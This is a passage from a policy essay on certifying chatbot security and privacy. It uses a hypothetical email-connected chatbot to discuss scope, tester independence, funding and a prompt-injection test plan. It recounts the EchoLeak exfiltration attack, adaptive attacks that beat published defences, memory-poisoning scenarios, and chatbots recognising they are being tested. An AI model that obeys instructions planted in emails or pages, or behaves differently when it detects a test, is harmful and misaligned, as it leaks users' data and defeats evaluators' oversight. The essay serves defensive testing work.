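| Version | Release 7.2, as Fellgate served it on 2 November 2026 |
| Components | Fingerprints of the model, system prompt, both safety filters and connector software; the setting that controls how much chance affects each answer |
| Features | Web search; memory; email connector with permission to search, read, draft and send |
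| Settings | Tested with all features on, and again with a new account's default settings. In both cases Tansy shows the recipient and full text of each email and waits for approval before sending |
| Data flows: conversations | Go to Fellgate and the model's developer. The developer keeps them for 7 days to detect abuse. Fellgate keeps them until the user deletes them |
| Data flows: search | Search terms go to an outside search company, without the user's name |
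| Data flows: email | Fellgate and the developer process email text to answer a request and delete it within 24 hours |
| Data flows: memory | Fellgate stores memories until the user deletes them |
| Exclusions | The optional "send without asking" setting; voice calls; all other connectors; Tansy for Business; the accuracy of answers; the security of the user's phone and email provider |

The statement would also list the claims that the certifier has to test:

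1. Text in an email or web page does not cause Tansy to send a message that the user has not approved.
2. Such text does not cause Tansy to pass anything from the inbox, memory or conversation to an outsider, including in a search term or web address.
3. Such text does not add, change or erase a memory without the user's approval.
4. Nobody can use Tansy to reach another user's conversations, memories or email.
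5. Neither Fellgate nor the developer trains models on email text, or on conversations unless the user has opted in.
6. Conversations and memories that a user deletes disappear from working systems within 30 days and from backups within 90.
7. Fellgate's staff open a conversation only when the user has reported a problem with it, and every access leaves a record.

No tester can show that an attack will never work, so "does not" in the first three claims has to mean that the attack success rate stays below a limit set by the standard. The last three claims depend mostly on records held by Fellgate and the developer.

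The second claim includes the web address because of the password-reset attack. The third claim matters because a false memory can outlast the conversation in which an attacker planted it. If a web page causes Tansy to remember that the user's accountant has a new email address, the user may approve a message to the wrong person weeks later, even though Tansy shows the recipient and waits for approval as the settings require.

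Fellgate would find some of this hard to supply because it rents the model and may never see the file. The developer would have to give the fingerprint to the certifier. UL Solutions' terms already require customers to direct their subcontractors to cooperate, but a start-up has little power to direct one of the largest AI companies. If the developer refused, the certifier could list a dated version name instead and note in the scope statement that it relied only on the developer's statement that the model hadn't changed.

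The certifier should examine exclusions most closely. Fellgate might want to exclude email attachments, or messages in languages other than English, because testing them costs extra. The certifier should refuse, because the attacker decides whether to send an attachment or write in Portuguese. An exclusion is reasonable when the user controls the feature and can see that it lies outside the listing. Excluding "Send without asking" is reasonable if the setting is off by default and Tansy warns anyone who turns it on, but not if Fellgate invites every user to turn it on right after they link their email.

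### How a narrow scope misleads

The Qcells certificate shows how easily readers can mistake what a certificate covers. According to its case study, UL Solutions evaluated an "identified AI-based control component" within the energy management system, and this component became eligible for the UL Mark. The summary at the top of the March press release names the whole system, and a later paragraph explains that the certificate is for an AI-based optimisation agent inside it. Anyone who read only the summary would have misidentified the certified product, even though the announcement came from the certifier, which had every reason to be exact. An app-store page would have even less room to explain what was certified.

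Fellgate could be much more misleading without writing anything false. It could get Tansy listed with every connector off and advertise "Tansy 7.2, independently tested for security". If four in five users had linked their email, the listing would describe a configuration that only a fifth of them used. Fellgate could also list only the paid plan while most people used the free one, or list the security claims and leave out privacy. UL Solutions' terms forbid advertising that gives a misleading impression of its findings, but that rule is hard to enforce when every word is true and the omitted details are in a document that few people open.

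Publishing the scope statement is necessary, but it mainly helps journalists, email providers and others who are paid to read it. Everyone else needs the standard to set a minimum scope. That minimum should include every feature that is on by default, every feature the company advertises beside the mark, and every route by which a stranger's text can reach the model. A company that wanted to leave its email connector out of scope would then have to remove it from the listed product or go without a listing.

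The objection to a strict minimum is that companies release experimental features all the time and would have to choose between the mark and the new feature. Most would choose the feature. A certifier could allow some experiments outside the scope as long as the app hides the mark whenever one of them is on. UL can't hide the logo on a toaster when someone uses it in a way the listing doesn't cover, but Fellgate could hide its mark in an app with a few lines of code.

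## Choosing the testers and paying them

Once Fellgate and a certifier have agreed on a scope statement for Tansy, testers have to attack the chatbot and go through the company's records, and someone has to pay them. In most certification schemes the manufacturer pays. This is convenient because the manufacturer profits from the mark and can pass the cost on to its customers, but the manufacturer also wants its product to pass.

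Charging the same fee for a pass and a fail removes the most direct pressure on a certifier to pass products, but a manufacturer that dislikes a result can still take its next product to a rival certifier.

### UL as a business

Merrill's laboratory is now UL Solutions, a publicly traded company with a nonprofit parent, the standards body ULSE. At the end of 2025, ULSE owned 61.6% of the company's stock and held 94.1% of the votes, according to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The shares have traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024.

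UL Solutions (2026) reported revenue of $3.05 billion for 2025. About 28% of it came from certification testing and 33% from ongoing certification, which includes factory inspections, repeat tests of samples and the use of labels. UL therefore earns more from keeping products certified than from testing them the first time. It has a strong reason to protect the mark's reputation, but it also loses recurring income whenever it withdraws a certification.

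UL can afford to lose a customer because it has more than 80,000, who spent an average of about $38,000. A chatbot certifier might have a few dozen, and one or two AI companies could supply most of its income. If one of them left after a bad result, the certifier might have to lay off staff.

Selling other services to the same customers creates another conflict of interest. The annual report describes a plan to increase UL's "share of wallet", and about 65% of its global and strategic accounts also bought software or advisory services in 2025. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, forbids them to act as consultants on the products they certify. But an engineer who fails a product may still put a colleague's sale to that customer at risk.

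Customers also influence what UL tests for. In Brady's *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap* (2026), chief executive Jennifer Scanlon says UL's engineers begin an outline of investigation, such as UL 3115, by asking customers what worries them. The engineers then add their own concerns. Those customers don't include the people whose email a chatbot might leak.

The nonprofit parent, ULSE, offers some protection. In its annual report, UL Solutions warns investors that ULSE could publish standards that force customers to redesign their products, and that those customers might respond in ways that hurt the company. But ULSE also benefits when the company does well, and received more than $60 million in dividends from its shares in 2025. It is probably less likely than ordinary investors to weaken the mark for short-term profit, but the manufacturer still pays for each test.

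### How OSHA recognises laboratories

A government can decide who is fit to test without doing any testing itself. OSHA requires employers to use approved equipment and recognises about 20 laboratories that can approve it. Until 1988 its rules named only UL and Factory Mutual, an insurers' laboratory. A rival, MET Laboratories, went to court, and OSHA opened the system to any laboratory that qualified.

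To qualify, a laboratory needs suitable staff and equipment, and it must inspect the factories that make the products it lists. It must also be completely independent of the companies that make or sell the equipment it tests, and of the employers who have to use approved equipment. In practice, this rule mainly restricts ownership and control. A toaster company can't own the laboratory that lists its toasters, but it can pay the laboratory's fees.

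OSHA recognizes each laboratory only for particular sites and standards. OSHA's *Intertek Testing Services NA, Inc*, the entry for UL's rival, covers more than 30 sites, from Illinois to Shenzhen, and a long list of standards, many of them UL's. Intertek can therefore list an electric heating pad under UL 130 without involving UL. This competition keeps prices down, but it also lets manufacturers look for the most lenient laboratory. OSHA audits the laboratories and can revoke their recognition, so a laboratory that becomes too lenient risks losing much of its business.

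A chatbot scheme should copy OSHA's practice of recognising testers for one standard at a time, because a firm that is excellent at testing for prompt injection may know very little about how companies delete data from backups. But OSHA's definition of independence doesn't cover the tester's fee, and there is good evidence that the fee matters.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested what happens when someone other than the audited company pays the auditor. Their *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute already had to choose and pay an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and send the readings to the state regulator.

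The economists worked with the regulator to divide 473 factories at random into two groups. Nothing changed for 240 of them. The other 233 each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, which the economists called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

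The engineers also took measurements at the factories that kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut the most. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly when the pool paid them, which suggests that the false reporting was due more to the arrangement than to the auditors.

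The experiment introduced random assignment, the pooled fee and the back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also can't show whether adopting only the cheapest of them would work. Gujarat made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

### A gas-powered alarm clock

Gujarat's auditors at least visited the factories, whereas the US government used to rely on manufacturers' own reports for most ENERGY STAR products. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake companies and applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist.

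ENERGY STAR approved 15 of the fake products, rejected two, and did not respond about the other three. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a portable generator and a "room cleaner" whose photograph showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater. Real companies contacted two of the fake firms to ask about buying their products, because the firms appeared on ENERGY STAR's list of partners.

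The GAO published its results in March 2010. From January 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency required manufacturers seeking the Energy Star label to have their products tested in a laboratory it recognised and to have an approved certification body review the results. These checks should prevent fictitious products like the GAO's alarm clock from being certified. But manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, so the reform left in place the incentive that Duflo and her colleagues found damaging.

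### Insurers, governments and subscribers

Insurers have less reason to want a false pass, because they pay when the product fails. American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating, and manufacturers began redesigning their cars.

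Insurer-funded testing works for cars because nearly every car has an insurer and nearly every serious crash leads to a claim. Most chatbot users have no insurance against harm a chatbot might cause. If a chatbot leaks someone's conversations about her marriage, she may never find out, and she may not be owed any compensation. Insurers would have little reason to fund tests for that kind of failure.

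The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to involve insurers in testing again. An audit firm, such as Desai's Schellman, checks an AI agent against the AIUC-1 standard, and testers attack the agent. The results then help an insurer decide whether to cover the agent's failures and at what price. This is close to what Merrill did in Chicago, and it gives a company an immediate financial reason to fix what the testers find.

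How well AIUC's arrangement solves the incentive problem depends on who bears the losses. If AIUC or its auditors lost money whenever a certified agent failed, they would want strict tests. If AIUC mostly earned commission while a partner insurer paid the claims, it would have a reason to certify leniently, at least until the partner noticed. AIUC also writes the standard, approves the auditors and arranges the insurance, so a company that thinks the standard is too weak or too strict has nobody independent to complain to.

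Taxpayers could fund the tests instead. A public laboratory doesn't need repeat business, and it can test a product whose maker would never have applied. But it depends on ministers, who can cut its budget and may want good relations with large AI companies.

Subscribers and donors pay for some of the most independent product testing. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, takes no advertising and buys the products it tests at retail. In 2025 it examined six voice-cloning services and found that four had no meaningful safeguards against copying someone's voice without consent. That year Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for parents, worked with a Stanford psychiatry laboratory to test companion chatbots, using testers who posed as teenagers. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use these chatbots.

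A chatbot company can't dismiss testers like these, so they are a useful check on official certifiers. But they see only what a customer sees, so they couldn't find out whether Fellgate's staff read conversations. Donor funding doesn't guarantee independence from the industry, either. Common Sense Media has partnered with OpenAI since January 2024 to produce AI guidance for families and schools.

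### Auditing the leading AI companies

The fullest proposal for outside examination of AI companies is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It argues that auditors need confidential information to check the leading developers' claims about safety and security. Its many contributors include staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, which could sell such audits or related services, as well as academics and nonprofit researchers with less to gain.

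They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks with one system, through a programming interface; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
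| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, logs, incident records, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

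Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

They want audits to cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and miss a more dangerous one at the same company. A company-wide finding is too broad for a mark on one chatbot, but the interviews and internal records they demand are suited to checking the privacy claims in a listing.

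They go further than OSHA on independence. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, though this would exclude some of the best-qualified people because many experts in the field own such shares. Staff should wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditors should also avoid depending heavily on one client. The usual warning threshold in other industries is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but they doubt it would work here because there are so few leading developers.

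There are also few auditors. The paper estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known nonprofits, had between 21 and 50 employees, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

The authors say that at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. They list insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers and an industry levy as possibilities, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how they perform. They ask for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors.

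### Seals for sale

IEEE, the engineers' association, offers a much cheaper option. It charges $499 a year to list an assessed product in its CertifAIEd registry and a one-time fee of $2,999 to upgrade to full certification. Those fees cover the registry and the certificate, so the assessor's work may cost far more. At about a hundredth of the price, this option is unlikely to match an AAL-1 audit.

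Most of the new seals concern governance. According to Shashoua's *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (2026), AIQA Global, a Chicago firm, scores organisations from 0 to 200 on 250 data points. Only 50 of the points are for technical robustness. On 5 November 2026 the firm launched a seal for products, and the headline of its *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) says that buyers can now check for it. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, for products with AI built in, also involves a review of governance and compliance. Neither description mentions anyone attacking the product to test it.

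AIQA's chairman, James Malackowski, compares the score to a credit rating. The comparison is unfortunate because bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Shashoua also reports that AIQA can refer clients with security weaknesses to a partner firm, SecureSky. These referrals may be useful to clients, but a certifier should have to disclose whether it earns anything from them.

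TrustArc combines the roles of adviser and certifier more openly. It offers companies a report on where they fall short, advice on how to fix the problems, and then the TRUSTe seal. Having advised a client on how to qualify makes it harder for a certifier to refuse that client the seal.

A certification can be free and still rely on applicants' unchecked answers. The government-backed Dubai AI Seal costs nothing to apply for, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and ranks successful companies in tiers from E up to S. Applicants supply the details of their own AI practices. If officials don't check those details, a company could get the seal by submitting false ones, as was possible with the old ENERGY STAR label.

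### Access, and protection from the company

Tansy's tester should first open and pay for ordinary customer accounts under invented names, so that it can compare what the public gets with what Fellgate provides for the test. If the two behave differently, the tester should stop and find out why.

Ordinary accounts aren't enough, though. Trying one attack 300 times would probably trigger Fellgate's usage limits, so the tester needs accounts without those limits, linked to inboxes full of invented email. It also needs the system prompt, the connector's permissions and a log of every action Tansy attempts. From the log, the tester can tell if an attack fooled the model and only a later safeguard stopped it.

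Brundage and colleagues would let auditors switch safety filters on and off even at AAL-1, which would show how much of a chatbot's protection comes from the filters. Checking the privacy claims requires access closer to AAL-2: contracts, deletion records, logs of which staff opened which conversations, and interviews with the people responsible. The tester doesn't need a copy of the model or a full accounting of the company's computing power, so a chatbot listing should cost less than a full AAL-2 audit.

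Fellgate would reasonably worry about its secrets and its users' data, so the tester could examine the most sensitive records at Fellgate's office, on a monitored computer, and leave with only its notes. The tester also needs some secrecy, because a company could train its next version on the test attacks, and the chatbot might then pass without being any safer against new ones. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

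Companies can punish a tester without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. Facebook said the researchers' browser extension collected users' data without permission, while the researchers said it collected data only from volunteers. Whoever was right, Facebook could end the research immediately because it controlled the accounts.

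The listing contract should take away that power before testing starts. Fellgate would agree not to suspend test accounts, sue over good-faith testing within the agreed rules, or end the contract because of a finding. The contract would also let the certifier publish its decision and the main reasons. If Fellgate withheld a record without a good explanation, the certifier would assume the record was unfavorable to Fellgate, as financial auditors may do when a client obstructs them.

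Outside researchers, who have no contract, need a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects them from being sued or losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who disclose their findings responsibly and handle sensitive information carefully. They would also extend a safe harbour to auditors, since a developer could sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. But they warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when someone is harmed. A tester who skips half the attacks and still signs the report should be open to a lawsuit.

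None of this helps if the company hires a more lenient tester the following year. The only way to prevent that is to have someone other than the company choose and pay the tester.

### A common fund for chatbot testing

The Gujarat design is the best starting point. Every company that wants a listing would pay into a fund run by a nonprofit, with AI companies and testers holding a minority of the board seats. The fund would pick a tester at random from those qualified for the standard and free of conflicts of interest, and would pay a fixed fee high enough to cover thorough testing. A second tester would repeat part of the work on some of the chatbots. Testers whose results were confirmed would earn a bonus, and those who repeatedly missed obvious problems would get no more assignments.

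Suppose 40 chatbots joined, with two billion users between them, and each test cost $400,000, which is within the estimated range for AAL-1. The tests would cost $16 million a year. Back-checks on ten of the chatbots, at half the price, would add $2 million, and running the fund might add another $2 million. A charge of one cent per user would cover the $20 million total. Fellgate, with ten thousand users, would owe only $100, so the fund would need a minimum fee of perhaps a few thousand dollars to discourage careless applications. Retesting after updates would raise the total, possibly by a lot.

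The fund could also copy the GAO by building a chatbot with known weaknesses, inventing a company to go with it, and submitting the chatbot for testing. A tester who missed a planted flaw that any competent attacker would find would have to explain why.

These decoys would help because honest testers can get different results by chance, a problem that Gujarat's engineers had in a milder form. An attack that works once in a hundred tries should succeed about three times in 300, but one tester could easily see a single success and another five. A disagreement between two testers therefore proves little unless it is large or happens often. With a decoy, the fund knows the right answer in advance. But a decoy can only pass for a small, obscure product, so it can show whether a tester is competent but not whether they would dare to fail the most popular chatbot in the world. The fund still needs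 back-checks for that.

The fund would still depend on the companies that pay into it, especially the largest. If one chatbot had half the users, its owner would pay half the bill, and the fund's managers would be reluctant to upset it. Capping any company's share at, say, 20% would reduce this danger but raise the charge for everyone else. Large companies would also object to paying for their competitors' tests. With so few qualified testers, random assignment might mean choosing between two firms that the company already knew well. The fund would also need a grant from a government, a foundation or a group of insurers to begin, because it would have no money until companies joined.

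The most serious weakness is that companies could stay out of the fund. Gujarat's factories had to be audited by law, and the regulator could punish them for what the auditors found. A chatbot company that disliked the fund could buy a $2,999 certificate instead and post it on its website. An email provider could prevent this by giving inbox access only to chatbots whose tests the fund had arranged.

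## Testing security and setting the pass mark

Even an independent, well-paid tester can run a bad test. The oldest objection to a UL for software is that attackers look for ways around the standard, a problem that doesn't arise with electrical faults like short circuits.

### Earlier attempts

L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, thought UL's tests of safes offered a model for testing software security. Its member tan explained in *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* (1999) that UL gives expert safecrackers a sample, a set of permitted tools and a time limit. A safe rated TL-30 has survived 30 minutes of actual work without torches or explosives, but nobody claims it is impossible to open. A new version of the safe has to earn its own rating, and L0pht proposed the same rule for every version of a program.

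Even tan saw problems with the comparison. A jeweller notices an empty safe on Monday morning, but a hacker usually copies data and leaves the original. The theft may go unnoticed for months, which makes the time limit meaningless. Companies also preferred to absorb their losses quietly, so insurers had little reason to demand a rating.

Two years later the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in a column, *Inside Risks*, that network security should not be rated like safes, "not now, and possibly not ever". Safecracking tools barely change, he wrote, while new attacks on software appear constantly. Testing a program of any size would cost millions and still miss flaws. Products that are secure on their own can be insecure when combined, and the biggest problem with firewalls was bad configuration. He also doubted that a grade could mean anything. Once someone publishes an attack on a program,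 everyone else can repeat it easily, so a program that scored 10 yesterday might deserve a 1 today.

Some of this applies less to chatbots, because Fellgate configures Tansy for everybody. But attacks on chatbots can be even easier to copy, because an attack can be a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone can paste into an email.

In April 2016 UL launched a certification programme for products that connect to a network, based on a new standard, UL 2900. Slides that UL presented in 2018 list its testing methods, including penetration testing (experts try to break in), fuzzing (a machine feeds the product malformed input to see whether it fails) and analysis of the code. The Security Ledger (2016) reported that reading the specifications cost $402 to $500. Brian Knopf of I Am The Cavalry, a group of security volunteers, complained that this would stop researchers from checking and improving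 them. UL replied that the fees paid for developing the standards.

Nextgov's *Is UL's cyber assurance program ready for prime time?* (2016) describes broader criticisms made by speakers at a software security conference that October. Kevin Greene of the Department of Homeland Security doubted that the available tools could produce enough evidence to certify software. Others worried that buyers would keep trusting a certified product after someone found a flaw in it, and that small firms couldn't afford the process, which cost $40,000 to $150,000. Ken Modeste, who led UL's cybersecurity services, accepted much of this. He said that no tool caught everything, but that most manufacturers used none, and solving 50 or 60 percent of their problems was better than nothing. The initial certificates would expire after 12 months.

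Modeste was right about careless mistakes. A check that removes half of a product's known flaws is much better than no check, but it protects much less against an attacker who needs only one remaining flaw.

UL 2900 didn't catch on with makers of consumer devices. In CNX Software's *UL IoT Security Rating System Ranks IoT Devices Security*, UL manager Laurens van Oijen concedes that it "set the bar too high" for most of them. UL then introduced five rating levels for connected devices, from Bronze to Diamond.

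### A test plan for Tansy

The plan starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Most of Tansy's attackers are strangers who can email a user or publish a web page that Tansy might read. They don't have the user's password, but the tester should assume they know Tansy well, because anyone can open an account and practise. Others are thieves with a password leaked from another site, or customers who try to reach someone else's conversations.

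Security tests can easily cover too few of the outcomes attackers want. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that an evaluation can try many wordings for a few harmful outcomes and leave the others untested. A chatbot that never forwards email to strangers might still obey an email that tells it to change the bank details in a summary of an invoice. None of the seven claims in Tansy's scope statement covers this kind of attack, so the standard should add one that does.

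| Part of the test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Sends malicious emails to invented inboxes, then asks Tansy for ordinary help | Tansy sends something without approval, or alters what it tells the user on a stranger's instructions |
| Web pages | Publishes malicious pages and asks questions that lead Tansy to them | As for email |
| Leaks through connectors | Puts a unique fake secret in each inbox and memory, and searches all outgoing traffic for it | The secret reaches an outsider by any route |
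| Memory | Starts a new conversation after each attack | Tansy has added, changed or lost a memory without approval |
| Accounts | Tries leaked passwords, password resets and requests for other users' data | The tester gets into another user's account or data |
| Ordinary use | Repeats the same tasks with no attack | Tansy can no longer do the job |

The row on ordinary use serves the same purpose as China's second question bank. It also gives the tester a baseline, which is why *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, runs every task with and without an attack. If Tansy makes the same mistake in both runs, the attack didn't cause it.

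The existing methods in UL 2900 are well suited to testing account security. The tester checks that Tansy limits password guesses, that a logged-out device stays logged out, and that the keys Tansy uses to open people's email are stored where a thief can't copy them. These protections don't involve the model, but their failure can be just as serious as a failure of the model. In March 2023 a bug in open-source software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

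Grading prompt injection requires more judgement. If Tansy reads a malicious email and tells the user, "This message is asking me to forward your passwords," it has behaved well. *INFUSE* likewise doesn't count noticing or quoting an attack as a compromise. If Tansy instead drafts the message to the stranger and waits for approval, the attack has fooled the model and only the approval screen has stopped it. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP, a benchmark for chatbots that browse the web, separates this kind of partial progress from attacks that reach their goal. Tansy's tester should record both, since plenty of users will approve a draft without reading it.

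### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that they could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot for office workers, by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email looked like normal business correspondence and had no effect until the recipient asked Copilot a question that led it to fetch the email along with internal files. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer. The recipient's app loaded the address automatically, as it would a picture, which sent the data out without the recipient clicking anything.

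Microsoft had defences at each stage. A classifier meant to spot malicious instructions missed these. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing a link. The app loaded content only from approved sites, but one of them, a Microsoft service, would pass requests on to unapproved sites. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it in June. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real customers.

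A laboratory that tested each of these defences separately against familiar attacks could easily have passed them all. To catch EchoLeak, it would have had to plant an email, ask an innocent question later, and watch everything that left the app. Reading the conversation wouldn't have been enough, because the email contained an instruction not to mention it. The fake secrets in Tansy's inboxes are there to detect such leaks. If one turns up in a request to an outside server, the tester knows something has leaked, even if nobody yet understands how.

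The tester still has to send an email that gets past the product's defences. Aim Labs' researchers studied one product until they found an attack that worked against its particular defences, and a list of standard attacks probably wouldn't have included that attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this kind of effort makes. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's rules). The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, mostly with automated search, and also held a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that mark or repeat text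 to keep the model on the user's task had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the tailored ones.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and tested each defence in isolation, so these figures don't predict how often a criminal would succeed against a finished product. They are still a good reason to distrust a low score on stock attacks. Benchmark scores for filters can also mislead. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on the records and lists that connectors actually return, and the results reversed the conclusions one would draw from comparing the detectors on benchmarks.

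*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for a share of $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through emails, web pages and files. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its answer gave the user no clue. Software checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer.

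Attackers succeeded against every model, in between 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so their task was easier than that of most criminals. But successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, which means the participants weren't running out of ideas.

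Some newer models do far better on attacks of this type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks in later competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan ran the tests, although Anthropic chose what to publish.

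The same document shows how little assurance such a score provides. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, learns from its failures. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, and it succeeded in 56.87%, a sixfold rise on the same model due purely to the better attacker. Anthropic's extra safeguards cut that to 12.80%, but at least one attack still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Shade had practised on those scenarios, an advantage that real attackers would usually lack.

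Nearly all the successful attacks in the coding tests came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that one of Anthropic's filters flags as a possible cybersecurity risk. Every success by the stronger Shade came this way, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a break. The filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. But a tester who examined only Fable 5.1 could have given a nearly perfect score to a product that, without its extra safeguards, failed more than half the time. If Tansy ever passes requests to a second model, that model belongs in the scope statement and in the test.

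Tansy's tester therefore needs a bank of attacks that Fellgate has never seen and a team of experts who adapt to Tansy's defences. The bank should draw on attacks that have beaten the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. New attacks are available because Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

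The experts could use the design in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which compares an attacker who uses a fixed page with one who can revise the page over ten rounds after seeing how the chatbot responds. If the second attacker succeeds much more often, that would suggest Tansy is safe mainly from people who haven't studied it.

### What 12 successes in 3,000 tries means

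Suppose the bank contains 300 attacks and the tester tries each one ten times, for a total of 3,000 tries. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the probability that all 3,000 fail would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tries is a quick way to get the same answer.

The same calculation applies to published results. In Anthropic's test of web browsing, none of the 1,100 attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. Three divided by 1,100 is about 0.27%, so this result is compatible with a success rate of one in 400. Red-teamers had also developed the attacks against an older model, and they might have done better if they had practised on the new safeguards.

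If 12 of Tansy's 3,000 tries succeed, the measured rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23% to 0.70% using the standard Wilson method. Small differences between products can easily be due to chance. For example, in one computer-use test, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Claude Opus 5. The intervals are roughly 0.02% to 0.26% and 0.08% to 0.42%, so Anthropic is right that it can't distinguish the difference from noise.

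Even at these low rates, many attacks succeed when a chatbot has many users. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and each user's chatbot reads one malicious email a year. Attackers would hijack a million chatbots at a rate of 0.1% and four million at 0.4%, where the interval runs from 2.3 million to 7 million. A criminal who sends hundreds of thousands of emails can make a living from success rates this low.

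The arithmetic also assumes that the tries are independent, but ten tries of the same attack aren't. In the extreme case, where each attack either always works or never does, the repeats add no information. The tester then has 300 results instead of 3,000, and if no attack succeeds, that only puts the rate below about 1%. The competition had a similar problem. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for models using tools such as email, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so another group of participants could easily have produced a rate well outside that interval.

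An even bigger problem is that the average can hide the most dangerous attack. Tansy's 12 successes, a rate of 0.4%, might come from 12 attacks that each worked once in ten tries, or from two that each worked six times in ten. In the second case, a criminal who found one of the two would use only that attack. If a million users' chatbots read an email containing that attack, it would hijack about 600,000 of them. The tester should therefore repeat the most successful attacks many more times and publish the worst rate beside the average. Someone outside the laboratory may still have a more effective attack than any in the bank.

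### Chatbots that recognise a test

These calculations hold only if Tansy behaves in the test as it does with real users. Fellgate could cheat by recognising the tester's account, but the model may also detect the test by itself, because invented inboxes often have tidy names, too few newsletters and one very suspicious email.

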